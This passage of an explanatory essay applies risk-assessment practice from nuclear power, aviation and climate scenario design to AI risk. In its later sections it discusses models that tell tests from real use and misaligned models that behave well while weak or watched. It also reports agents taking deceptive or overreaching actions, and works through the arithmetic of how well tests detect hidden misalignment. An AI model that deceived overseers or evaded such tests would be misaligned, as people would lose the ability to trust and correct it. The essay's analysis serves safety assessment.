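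Mistakes in the judgments that remain can be fatal. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing did not class a malfunction of this software as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The rule against single failures therefore did not stop the design, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

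### Why "credible" lost ground

Engineers planning for the maximum credible accident had reason to concentrate on a break in the largest pipe. In 1975, the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT tried to work out how reactors would actually fail. The team started with an initial fault, such as a leak, and drew branches for whether each safety system worked or failed. It then traced each system's failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. With failure rates for the parts, it could calculate how often each sequence of events would occur. If a certain leak happened once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling failed one time in 100, the two together would melt the core once in 100,000 years. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

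Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. Small leaks, other faults and human errors contributed more to the risk than a break in the largest pipe. The estimate was controversial. The study's public summary raised the question of how anyone could know it had included all accidents. In 1978, a review commissioned by the NRC found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, though the reviewers still thought the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

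Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water drained out, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. Designers had prepared the plant for a sudden break in its largest pipe, but a much smaller leak destroyed it. Very little radiation escaped, but regulators could no longer dismiss a melted core as incredible. In 1980, the NRC stopped excluding the most severe accidents from its environmental reviews.

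Probabilistic assessment then spread unevenly. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990) estimated how often reactor cores would be damaged at five US plants, how well the containment buildings would hold, and what would happen to people outside. NRC (1994) reviewed its staff's use of the method after its own advisers complained of inconsistency. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, called the plants' risk assessments "seriously flawed". It argued that the assessments calculated the probability of accidents but not the consequences, and that people were using the results to weaken protection. The first objection does not apply to the 1990 study, which covered consequences. The second is harder to dismiss, because a low calculated risk is an obvious argument for relaxing an expensive rule.

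Regulators do not rely on calculation alone to make this decision. In one proposed framework for licensing new reactors, the NRC would use a probabilistic assessment to choose which accidents to consider, but would keep several layers of protection in case the assessment was wrong.

The International Atomic Energy Agency revised its design standards after the 2011 Fukushima tsunami overwhelmed defences built for a smaller wave. The standards now include two further categories of accident. The first, design extension conditions, covers accidents worse than the design basis, including some in which the core melts. Designers must still limit the radioactive release, but they may use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones required for design basis accidents. The second category covers accidents that would cause a large or early release. These must be "practically eliminated", which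 means that designers must show they are physically impossible or, with a high level of confidence, extremely unlikely.

A reactor designer can therefore no longer dismiss an accident just by calling it incredible. An accident outside the design basis may still need some protection, and the designer must give reasons why the worst ones will not happen.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Engineers use a cut-off to choose which events to analyse and an acceptance criterion to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Britain has published acceptance criteria since 1988, when its Health and Safety Executive responded to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant.

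British regulators treat a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year as intolerable for workers in all but exceptional cases. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is one in 10,000 a year. Below one in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and regulators usually ask for nothing more. Between these levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than their safety benefit is worth.

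These limits protect individuals but can miss disasters that kill many people at once. In 2001, the Executive added a criterion for such disasters. The risk is intolerable if a single industrial site has more than a one in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

### What carries over to AI

The rule against single failures carries over best to AI, because it works without an agreed failure rate. A developer can assume that its filter fails, a thief copies the model, or the model is trying to deceive its overseers, and then ask whether that failure alone would lead to a catastrophe. The chemical rules would also be easy to copy. A developer could publish one scenario with fixed, pessimistic assumptions, such as a stolen model with its safeguards removed, alongside a more likely one, such as a user who gets past the filter for a week.

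Estimating accident rates from past failures works less well for AI than for aircraft. The NRC can give a crash rate per mile because aircraft have flown billions of miles and next year's will fly in much the same way. A leading AI model may be in use for only a few months before a different one replaces it. A developer can test a model millions of times, and if 30 million independent tests produce no failures, standard statistics give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10 million. But that limit applies to real use only if the tests resemble it and would detect a failure, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use.

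AI developers also can't easily calculate the rate from the parts, as aircraft makers do. Engineers know how often a given type of valve sticks, but none of a neural network's billions of internal numbers has a known failure rate or a written requirement to check it against.

Independence is also difficult to show. If a model wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter and account monitoring each miss 1%, one dangerous request in a million gets through, provided the three fail independently. But a plausible story about vaccine research might get past all three, especially if they rely on similar AI models. Under the FAA's approach, the developer would have to treat them as one safeguard until it could show that they fail independently. Hidden failures also matter for AI. The misconfiguration that connected Anthropic's cybersecurity tests to the internet, for example, did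 no harm until a model acted on it.

A probability cut-off is hardest to apply to deliberate attacks. The NRC's formula covers only accidental crashes, because hijackers choose their targets and flight statistics cannot be used to estimate how often they will attack. In 2009, the NRC decided that designers of new reactors must assess the impact of a large airliner regardless of its probability. They have to show that, with little reliance on operators, the reactor core would stay cool or its containment would stay intact, and the spent fuel would remain protected. For attacks on the ground, the NRC uses a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their weapons, training and inside help.

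When nuclear regulators had to plan for attackers, they went back to bounding events. In AI companies' threat models, a novice with a basic science degree is a kind of design basis threat, and a developer can measure how well its safeguards hold against such a person without knowing how many would try.

### Recent attempts to calculate AI risk

Several groups have tried to apply probabilistic assessment to AI anyway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for assessing a whole AI system. Assessors examine its abilities, knowledge and access, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and place the likelihood and severity of that harm in bands. They have to record their evidence and assumptions, so others can dispute a particular step.

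*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Rasmussen's method. It breaks nine kinds of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. It combines these estimates with the same arithmetic as a reactor study. Nobody has failure rates for the steps, so experts, and AI models standing in for experts, estimated the inputs by judging what scores on two tests of hacking ability imply about real attacks.

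Engels, Baek and colleagues measured one of the missing probabilities directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by having weaker AI models try to oversee stronger ones in four games. When the stronger model had an advantage that would win about ten of eleven ordinary contests, the overseer succeeded 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 10% of the time at spotting a flaw hidden in computer code. These rates apply to games, and they are far below the reliability that engineers expect of a safety system.

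Anthropic's formula for misalignment risk, in its August 2026 report, has the structure of a probabilistic assessment but few of the numbers.

The clearest estimates concern biological weapons. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting lab work, and fell back to 0.4% if society also screened orders for synthetic DNA and companies put strong safeguards on their models. Most of the experts expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but tests suggested that a model had already done so by the time the study came out.

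Even the lowest of these figures is 30,000 times the NRC's cut-off, so nobody could screen the scenario out. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the criterion. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill about one in 80,000 of the world's population. At 1.5% a year, the average person's annual risk of dying in it would be about one in 5 million, which Britain would call broadly acceptable. Yet 1.5% is 75 times the frequency that Britain considers intolerable for an industrial accident with 50 deaths. Britain wrote both criteria for industrial sites, and an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people. Still, a developer that used only the criterion for individual risk could declare almost any rare catastrophe acceptable.

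The experts' totals are guesses, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten, but comparisons between them are probably more reliable. Rasmussen's total was hard to defend, but he was right that small leaks and human error deserved more attention than a break in the largest pipe. Similarly, if the experts' errors affect all three figures about equally, the safeguards would still remove more than nine-tenths of the risk that AI added.

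## How do climate scientists decide which futures are plausible?

Nobody can count how often a century turns out a certain way, as engineers can count how often pipes break. To estimate how warm the world will be in 2100, climate scientists have to assume how much coal, oil and gas people will burn by then and how much forest they will clear. An emissions scenario lists the yearly greenhouse gas emissions, air pollution and land use that would follow from one set of these assumptions, and a climate model takes those amounts as input.

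Several groups of researchers use these scenarios in turn. One projects population and economic growth, and another works out the energy use, farming and emissions that would follow. Climate modellers then calculate temperature and rainfall, which other researchers use to study crops or coasts. The groups' results can be combined only if they all use the same scenarios. So the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which coordinates experiments among the world's climate modelling centres, adopts a common set every six to eight years.

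The set of scenarios has to be small because the most detailed models take so much computing time. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the current round, CMIP7, ask centres to run seven of them to 2150. Ideally, each centre would run each one at least five times, to separate the effect of emissions from natural variation. That comes to about 4,400 simulated years per model. Faster programs called emulators can fill some gaps, but they are still poor at reproducing daily weather and how heat and rain vary together. A future left off the list therefore gets much less study than one on it, which can shape thousands of papers.

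### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The best-known emissions scenario, RCP8.5, is one of four described in *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011). Researchers reviewed 324 existing scenarios, found 37 that met their criteria, and settled on four levels of warming influence. They wanted the levels to span the published range, with gaps wide enough for climate models to give distinguishable results, and they chose an even number so that there would be no obvious middle scenario. To count as plausible, a scenario had to be free of contradictions, and experts had to judge it "a plausible story of the future".

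The 8.5 in RCP 8.5 is the radiative forcing, the extra energy in watts per square metre that greenhouse gases and other human influences would add to the climate system by 2100. In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. They said the scenario's main purpose was to provide input to climate models.

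A scenario without climate policy is called a baseline, and RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of published baselines. That doesn't mean it had a one in ten chance of happening or being exceeded, because published scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, and modellers sometimes write an extreme one just to see what would follow. But RCP8.5 did not look absurd in 2011. Over the previous decade, global carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*.

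Many people later treated RCP8.5 as the expected future. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable portion of recent climate impact studies focused on it and that people frequently called it "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame this on poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

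The design of the set probably contributed. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that the designers presented as a baseline, so it was the natural choice for anyone who wanted to show a world without climate policy. The designers left out a middle scenario, presumably to stop people from adopting one as a forecast, but many people adopted the highest one instead.

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". They also questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

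Some researchers defended RCP8.5 by looking at total emissions instead of yearly ones. Warming depends mainly on the total because much of the CO2 that people emit stays in the air for centuries. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) described their argument that RCP8.5 was the closest match to total emissions so far and was therefore the most useful scenario for planning to mid-century. This argument is reasonable for designing a storm drain to last until 2050, but it is weak for describing 2100, because two paths can have the same total today and then diverge. Over the past decade, yearly emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle scenarios in the set.

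The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took a similar position in 2022. In a passage that the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters quotes, it called high-end scenarios very useful for exploring high-end risks but said that researchers should not present them as business as usual.

### What "plausible" means in the 2026 design

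In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the 2017 successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions.

Climate scientists require a "non-negligible" likelihood, and what counts as negligible depends on the purpose. Van Vuuren and colleagues reject a scenario as implausible once it is too unlikely to matter for their project. A future could therefore be too unlikely to include in a round of climate modelling but likely enough to matter to the designer of a nuclear waste store.

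Climate scientists suggest that one way to judge plausibility is to ask whether a causal pathway leads to the outcome and fits what scientists know about nature and society. OpenAI's definition requires only the causal pathway. Nobody has shown that people could not burn as much coal as RCP8.5 assumes, so that scenario might still be plausible by OpenAI's definition. It failed the climate scientists' standard because it had become too unlikely to be useful.

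Scenarios with strong climate policy also have to be feasible, so the designers considered, for example, how quickly countries could cut emissions or expand CO2 removal from the air. For the new top scenario, called High, they checked whether there was enough fossil fuel. High uses considerably more than known deposits could supply at current prices and with current technology, but considerably less than the estimated total in the ground. It therefore depends on new technology or higher prices making more of that fuel worth extracting.

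The High scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, countries abandon climate policies and turn to nationalism and regional conflict. Local opposition blocks wind farms, and material shortages stop solar panels and batteries from getting cheaper.

The designers don't give a probability for any scenario. Other researchers have published probabilities for future emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues say these depend on choices and judgments that many in the field don't share. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, says in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026) that leaving users to judge likelihood for themselves made scenarios like RCP8.5 easy to misunderstand. Her criticism seems right. Experts may never agree on a number, but even a rough description, such as "much less likely than the middle scenarios", would have made RCP8.5 harder to mistake for a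 forecast.

It is also hard to say exactly where plausibility ends. Pielke (2026), in *The Retreat Continues*, calculated that the High scenario's total fossil-fuel CO2 emissions up to 2100 fell from 4,349 billion tonnes in the April version to 3,438 billion in the final one. The April figures were placeholders, so the designers had not changed their minds about what was plausible. But they had expected the final figures to be roughly similar, and the difference equals more than 20 years of emissions at today's rate.

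### A future without climate damage

The designers judge every scenario as if climate change did no damage to people or nature. In the High scenario, the world warms by more than 3°C, but its farms, cities and economies develop as though the climate had stayed the same.

The scenarios leave out damage from climate change for two practical reasons. Researchers use the scenarios to calculate that damage, so they would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. The models that produce the scenarios also represent only some kinds of damage, and not in much detail.

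However, the assumption makes it harder to say how plausible High is. Severe droughts and floods might shrink the economy and its emissions, or frighten governments into acting. They might also make countries poorer and less willing to cooperate, and so delay the move away from coal. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption matters most for the high scenarios. Strictly speaking, they claim only that High would be plausible if warming did no harm.

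An AI developer makes a similar assumption if it describes an attack in which nobody notices or responds. Such a scenario can help the developer find out what a safeguard has to stop, but the developer should state the assumption whenever it uses the scenario to estimate risk.

### How the scientists reached their judgment

Because the judgment is subjective, Van Vuuren and colleagues asked many people to challenge it. The work began in June 2023 with a meeting in Reading, England. A scientific steering committee set up task groups that included outside experts, and later added members to represent more regions and disciplines. It presented its first ideas in two webinars that September.

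Late in 2023, the committee sent a draft to an advisory group of around 80 volunteers from around the world. In May 2024, it invited comments on another draft from scientists and other users, and the journal held a further public review before publication. Meanwhile, teams of modellers turned the written descriptions into numbers. The organisers wanted more than one version of each scenario and selected one for the climate models.

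Van Vuuren told Harvey that it had not been certain that the committee would drop the old worst case, and that some researchers had expected a more extreme replacement. Open review gave them a chance to argue for one. Such review doesn't guarantee a correct answer, especially since volunteer reviewers may share assumptions that outsiders would question. Some modelling experts also told Harvey that policymakers and the public still find the process opaque.

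### Why 4°C is still possible

The designers first expected their scenarios to produce between about 1.5°C and almost 3.5°C of warming above late nineteenth-century levels by 2100. After they released the final data on 1 September, Hausfather (2026) ran all seven scenarios through a simple climate model in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. The central estimates range from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous round's main scenarios in the same model.

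| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100: median (5–95% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Countries roll back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
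| Low | Rapid cuts, to keep warming likely below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of CO2 | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | The fastest plausible cuts | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Each range is wide because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. One uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. In Hausfather's model, the central estimate is 3°C and the 5–95% range is 2.0°C to 5.1°C. Another uncertainty is how much CO2 stays in the air, because warmer soils and oceans may absorb less of it.

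Switching from the SSP5-8.5 scenario to the High scenario lowers the central estimate of warming by 1.4°C. But if the climate's response is at the top of the range, High produces 1.1°C more warming than its central estimate, which cancels most of that reduction. Even the Medium scenario has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C of warming by 2100.

Warming also continues after 2100. Under High, warming has about a 60% chance of passing 4°C by 2150 and a 20% chance of reaching 5°C. In the Carbon Brief interview *Prof Detlef van Vuuren*, van Vuuren said High would by then produce radiative forcing similar to that of the old RCP8.5.

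Each of these percentages assumes a particular emissions path. Climate scientists can estimate probabilities for the physical response because they can check their models against past warming and ocean heat, but they have no comparable check on what governments and companies will decide. They ruled out one route to extreme warming when they declared RCP8.5's emissions implausible, but the temperatures that people associated with it can still happen.

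### Storylines for unlikely disasters

The standard scenarios are less useful for sudden changes, such as the rapid collapse of an ice sheet. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the models he works with are much better at smooth trends than at tipping points, where a small amount of extra warming sets off a large change.

Climate scientists can study such events by writing a storyline, a physically consistent account of how a particular event could unfold. (Scenario designers also use "storyline" for the social and economic story behind an emissions path.) Researchers might simulate a past storm with warmer air and seas and calculate how much more rain would fall on the city it hit. They don't first have to estimate how often such a storm will occur. The city can use the result to find which pumping station would fail first.

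The IPCC's 2021 report used a storyline for sea level. Its likely range for SSP5-8.5 reached about 1 metre by 2100, but the report said a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. This could happen if floating ice shelves broke up early and the ice behind them slid or crumbled into the sea much faster than most models predict. A port authority could reasonably ignore that possibility when building a cheap warehouse but plan for it when choosing the site of a power station.

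A storyline shows what an event would involve but not how likely it is, so comparing it directly with a central forecast can exaggerate the danger. Storylines can also go out of date. The IPCC's 2-metre figure assumed very high emissions, and researchers now need to work out how much of that storyline still applies under the High scenario.

### Did RCP8.5 mislead people or do its job?

On 16 May 2026, Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that the RCP8.5 projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that he was presumably referring to the IPCC, which had made no such admission and does not own or develop the scenarios.

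A year earlier, a Trump administration executive order had made the narrower criticism that presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome was misleading. Many climate scientists shared this view, including some who had designed the scenarios. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had never been a likely outcome and that calling it "business as usual" was incorrect.

In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, Liebreich argues that the scenario was implausible from the start, and that calling it "no longer" plausible hides this. He estimates that it required global coal use to grow about sevenfold between 2015 and 2100. If he is right, the designers' own standard of plausibility failed to rule out an implausible scenario in 2011, and the field took 15 years to correct the mistake.

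Defenders of RCP8.5 reply that a worst case can be useful even if it never comes true. Van Vuuren, who lives in the Netherlands, wants his government to consider more than the best guess when it decides how high to build dikes. He also compares considering RCP8.5 to allowing for traffic jams on a drive to Paris, which wouldn't be a mistake just because the driver arrived on time.

This is a good reason to include a worst case, but it doesn't address Liebreich's objection that this one was too extreme. Allowing for bad outcomes is sensible, but allowing for the most extreme ones would make planning impossible.

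Hausfather and colleagues take a middle position. They estimate that the average baseline in the literature led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with 2.8°C in the provisional Medium scenario. Real progress would then account for about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between RCP8.5 and Medium. The other 1°C is there because RCP8.5 was never a typical baseline. They stress that nobody can know where the world was heading, so the 0.7°C is only a rough estimate.

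People also disagree about what caused the progress. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, Pielke rejects climate policy as the explanation. Hausfather and colleagues reply that policy and technology are hard to separate, since subsidies in Germany and Japan helped make solar panels cheap. Either way, cheap solar power makes a large expansion of coal less likely.

On balance, RCP8.5 was a useful stress test but a misleading baseline. Suppose researchers estimate the benefit of a policy that limits warming to 2°C. Compared with RCP8.5, which leads to about 4.9°C of warming in Hausfather's model, the policy prevents about 2.9°C. Compared with the average baseline of 3.5°C, it prevents 1.5°C. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline therefore nearly doubles the apparent benefit of the same policy.

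Pielke concludes that tens of thousands of studies need careful reconsideration, including those that used SSP3-7.0. He says Van Vuuren and colleagues also declared that scenario implausible in their new design. They name only SSP5-8.5 as implausible, but his reading is understandable because SSP3-7.0 has about a third more emissions than a scenario they designed to be as high as plausible.

How much of a study needs to be reconsidered depends on what it was designed to find out. A finding that a crop fails at 4°C of warming remains valid whenever the world gets that warm. But if the study predicted that the crop would fail by 2090 unless governments acted, both the date and the claim that only government action would prevent the failure need to be reconsidered.

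### A label and a review date

Much of this trouble was avoidable. The scenario's designers said in 2011 that it was a high baseline, but people who used the data often left that out. An extreme scenario needs a label that states what it is for, what it should not be used for, and which assumptions it depends on. For RCP8.5, the label could have read: "Use this to test models and defences against very high emissions. Do not use it alone to estimate the benefits of climate policy."

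Van Vuuren and colleagues have partly done this for High, stating that it is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios. But that warning is in their paper, while modellers will work with data labelled "esm-scen7-h". Pielke expects some people to ignore the warning. Putting it in the data files and asking journals to check for it would make it harder to ignore.

RCP8.5 also needed a review date. CMIP replaces its scenarios regularly, but mostly on the schedule of the IPCC's reports rather than in response to evidence. The 2017 set kept a scenario with a forcing of 8.5 W/m². That scenario's projections began in 2015, so several of the projected years had passed before the IPCC used it in 2021. The designers could also have named events that would trigger an early review. RCP8.5 depended on decades of growth in coal use, so five years without growth would have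 been a sensible trigger.

An AI company could label its scenarios the same way. A stolen model with its filters removed is a good scenario for testing security, but a poor estimate of what will happen in an ordinary year. The company would have to review its scenarios much more often, probably with every major model. It should also review the ones it has rejected, because AI progress can make an implausible scenario plausible within months.

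## Can a scenario count if no test could refute it?

A review date for a scenario is useful only if evidence found by then could change the reviewers' minds. Critics of AI safety often complain that no evidence could. They say people who fear an AI catastrophe treat a model's bad behaviour as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something. The critics call such scenarios "unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong.

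The complaint covers four different problems, and only one of them is a reason to drop a scenario altogether.

### Four complaints in one word

Some claims are untestable in principle, such as the claim that a model has alien values that will never affect anything it does. No observation could bear on that claim, but nobody needs to guard against it, because values that never affect anything can't hurt anyone. Catastrophic scenarios are almost never untestable in this way, because they end in harm that people would notice.

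Many scenarios can be fully tested only if the catastrophe happens. We could learn for certain whether a large nuclear war would cause a worldwide famine only by fighting one, so researchers study parts of the scenario, such as how much smoke a burning city produces and how harvests respond when volcanic dust dims the sun.

Until late in some scenarios, we would observe the same things as if the AI were safe. A bookkeeper who plans to steal from the company's largest account keeps perfect books until she is put in charge of it. An honest bookkeeper's books would look the same, so the owner learns little from years of perfect books about which one he has hired. Similarly, a misaligned model in these scenarios behaves well for as long as it is weak or closely watched.

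Finally, people can adjust a theory to fit any result. Someone might predict that models will become hostile and, whenever they don't, say that the theory allowed for this all along. The fault then lies with the person, not the scenario. People can protect the theory that AI is safe in the same way.

### The charge

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what they want.

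Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker AI systems that come before superintelligence. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that asking for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence would be unreasonable.

Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is poor evidence of a model's goals, because developers trained the model to be friendly. According to Barnett and colleagues, this reasoning would make anyone a suspect. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, and no number of harmless cookies could prove otherwise, but we dismiss the idea because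 we have no specific evidence for it.

They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of adjusting their theory. In their account, the pair did not predict language models, or that such capable systems would be fairly easy to make friendly, but have consistently said that the new evidence fits what they always believed.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a related criticism of probability estimates. They describe three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past events. Astronomers use physics, together with counts of small asteroid impacts, to estimate how often large ones happen. Forecasters of human extinction caused by AI have no similar past events to count and no reliable theory to apply, so they have to rely on the third way, their own judgment.

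Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

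A forecaster's track record can't show whether their estimates of rare disasters are accurate, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with two imaginary forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she overestimates a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. Someone could therefore exaggerate the risk of rare disasters throughout a long career and still have an excellent track record.

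### Replies to the charge

Forecasts of safety can be just as hard to refute. The forecast that developers will keep finding and fixing problems is consistent with everything we see until a problem arrives that nobody can fix. If this forecast and a forecast of disaster predict the same observations today, current evidence can't refute either.

The two sides are not always equally easy to refute, however, because a forecast that rules something out is easier to test than a vaguer one. Barnett and colleagues' view can be tested to some extent. They say that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, observed problems and patched them. They also expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, which would give people time to make corrections. If each new generation became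 harder to control despite the patches, that would be evidence against their view.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the methods that work on weak systems to be tested for real only once, on a system strong enough to defeat humanity. The disagreement over this view is largely about how much researchers can learn about strong models from weak ones. They can test much of the scenario along the way if abilities grow gradually, but very little of it if abilities jump suddenly.

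A claim that nobody can check may still be true, but it is hard to justify being nearly certain of it. Unfalsifiability is therefore a much stronger objection to a book that says everyone dies than to a person who gives hidden misalignment a 10% chance and wants better monitoring.

The comparison with cookies is less convincing because we know from long experience that almost none of our colleagues are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also states that AI agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or to appear to have done so. This doesn't show that any agent wants to kill people, but it is some reason to check for more dangerous behavior.

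One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay commented that uncertainty about extinction risk weakens arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate it. If a forecaster who is good at ordinary questions greatly underestimated the risk of extinction, the error would also go undetected, because nobody would be left to score the forecast afterward.

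They think a government should not limit people's freedom because of a number that reasonable people can reject, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Lohn (2026) likewise points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that analysts can describe their uncertainty without asking experts for a probability.

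### What a clean test proves

Simple arithmetic can show what people disagree about when they dispute whether a model's good behaviour is reassuring. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden misalignment. Developers test them all and keep the ones that pass. For simplicity, assume the 900 sound models always pass.

| Misaligned models that the tests would catch | Misaligned models among those that pass | Chance that a model that passed is misaligned |
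| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 30% | 70 of 970 | about 7% |
| 95% | 5 of 905 | about 0.6% |

If p is the chance of misalignment before the tests and d is the share of misaligned models the tests would catch, the chance of misalignment after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Whether the absence of any sign of a plot is reassuring depends on d, the chance that a plot would be detected if there were one. Barnett and colleagues think everyday use would expose a plot, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would expose almost nothing. Anthropic's claim that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities is also largely a claim about d.

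Usually nobody knows d, which makes a clean result weaker evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose there is an even chance that the tests catch 95% of misaligned models and an even chance that they catch none, because the models can tell when they are being tested. On average, the tests would catch 47.5%. A clean result would then lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 5.5%, compared with about 0.6% if the tests were known to catch 95%.

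By the same arithmetic, good behaviour raises the chance that a model is deceptive only if sound models fail the tests more often than deceptive ones. If every model passes, the chance stays at 10%. If a fifth of the sound models failed by accident and every deceptive model passed, a clean result would raise the chance to about 12%. People who treat perfect behaviour as a sign of deception therefore need evidence that sound models would fail more often.

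Weak tests also change people's estimates only slightly. If a test that detects 30% of real cases finds nothing, someone who began at 50% ends at 41%, and someone who began at 0.1% ends at 0.07%. Narayanan and Kapoor can still ask where the starting estimate came from.

### Physicists who could not run the experiment

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. No safe experiment could settle this. Physicists on the American bomb project instead compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would radiate away. They found that the losses would always be larger, so the reaction would die out.

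Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument in 1946, the year after the first bomb test. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They were right about the atmosphere, but similar reasoning failed eight years later. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a 1954 American bomb test that released 15 megatons of energy when its designers had expected 4 to 8. The designers were experts in a mature science and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

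Particle colliders raised another question that nobody could safely answer by experiment. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island in 2000, some people worried that it might create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material. Physicists answered that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and other objects for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

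In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, they estimated a risk of less than one in a trillion a year, so the collider still seemed safe.

### Correcting for a wrong argument

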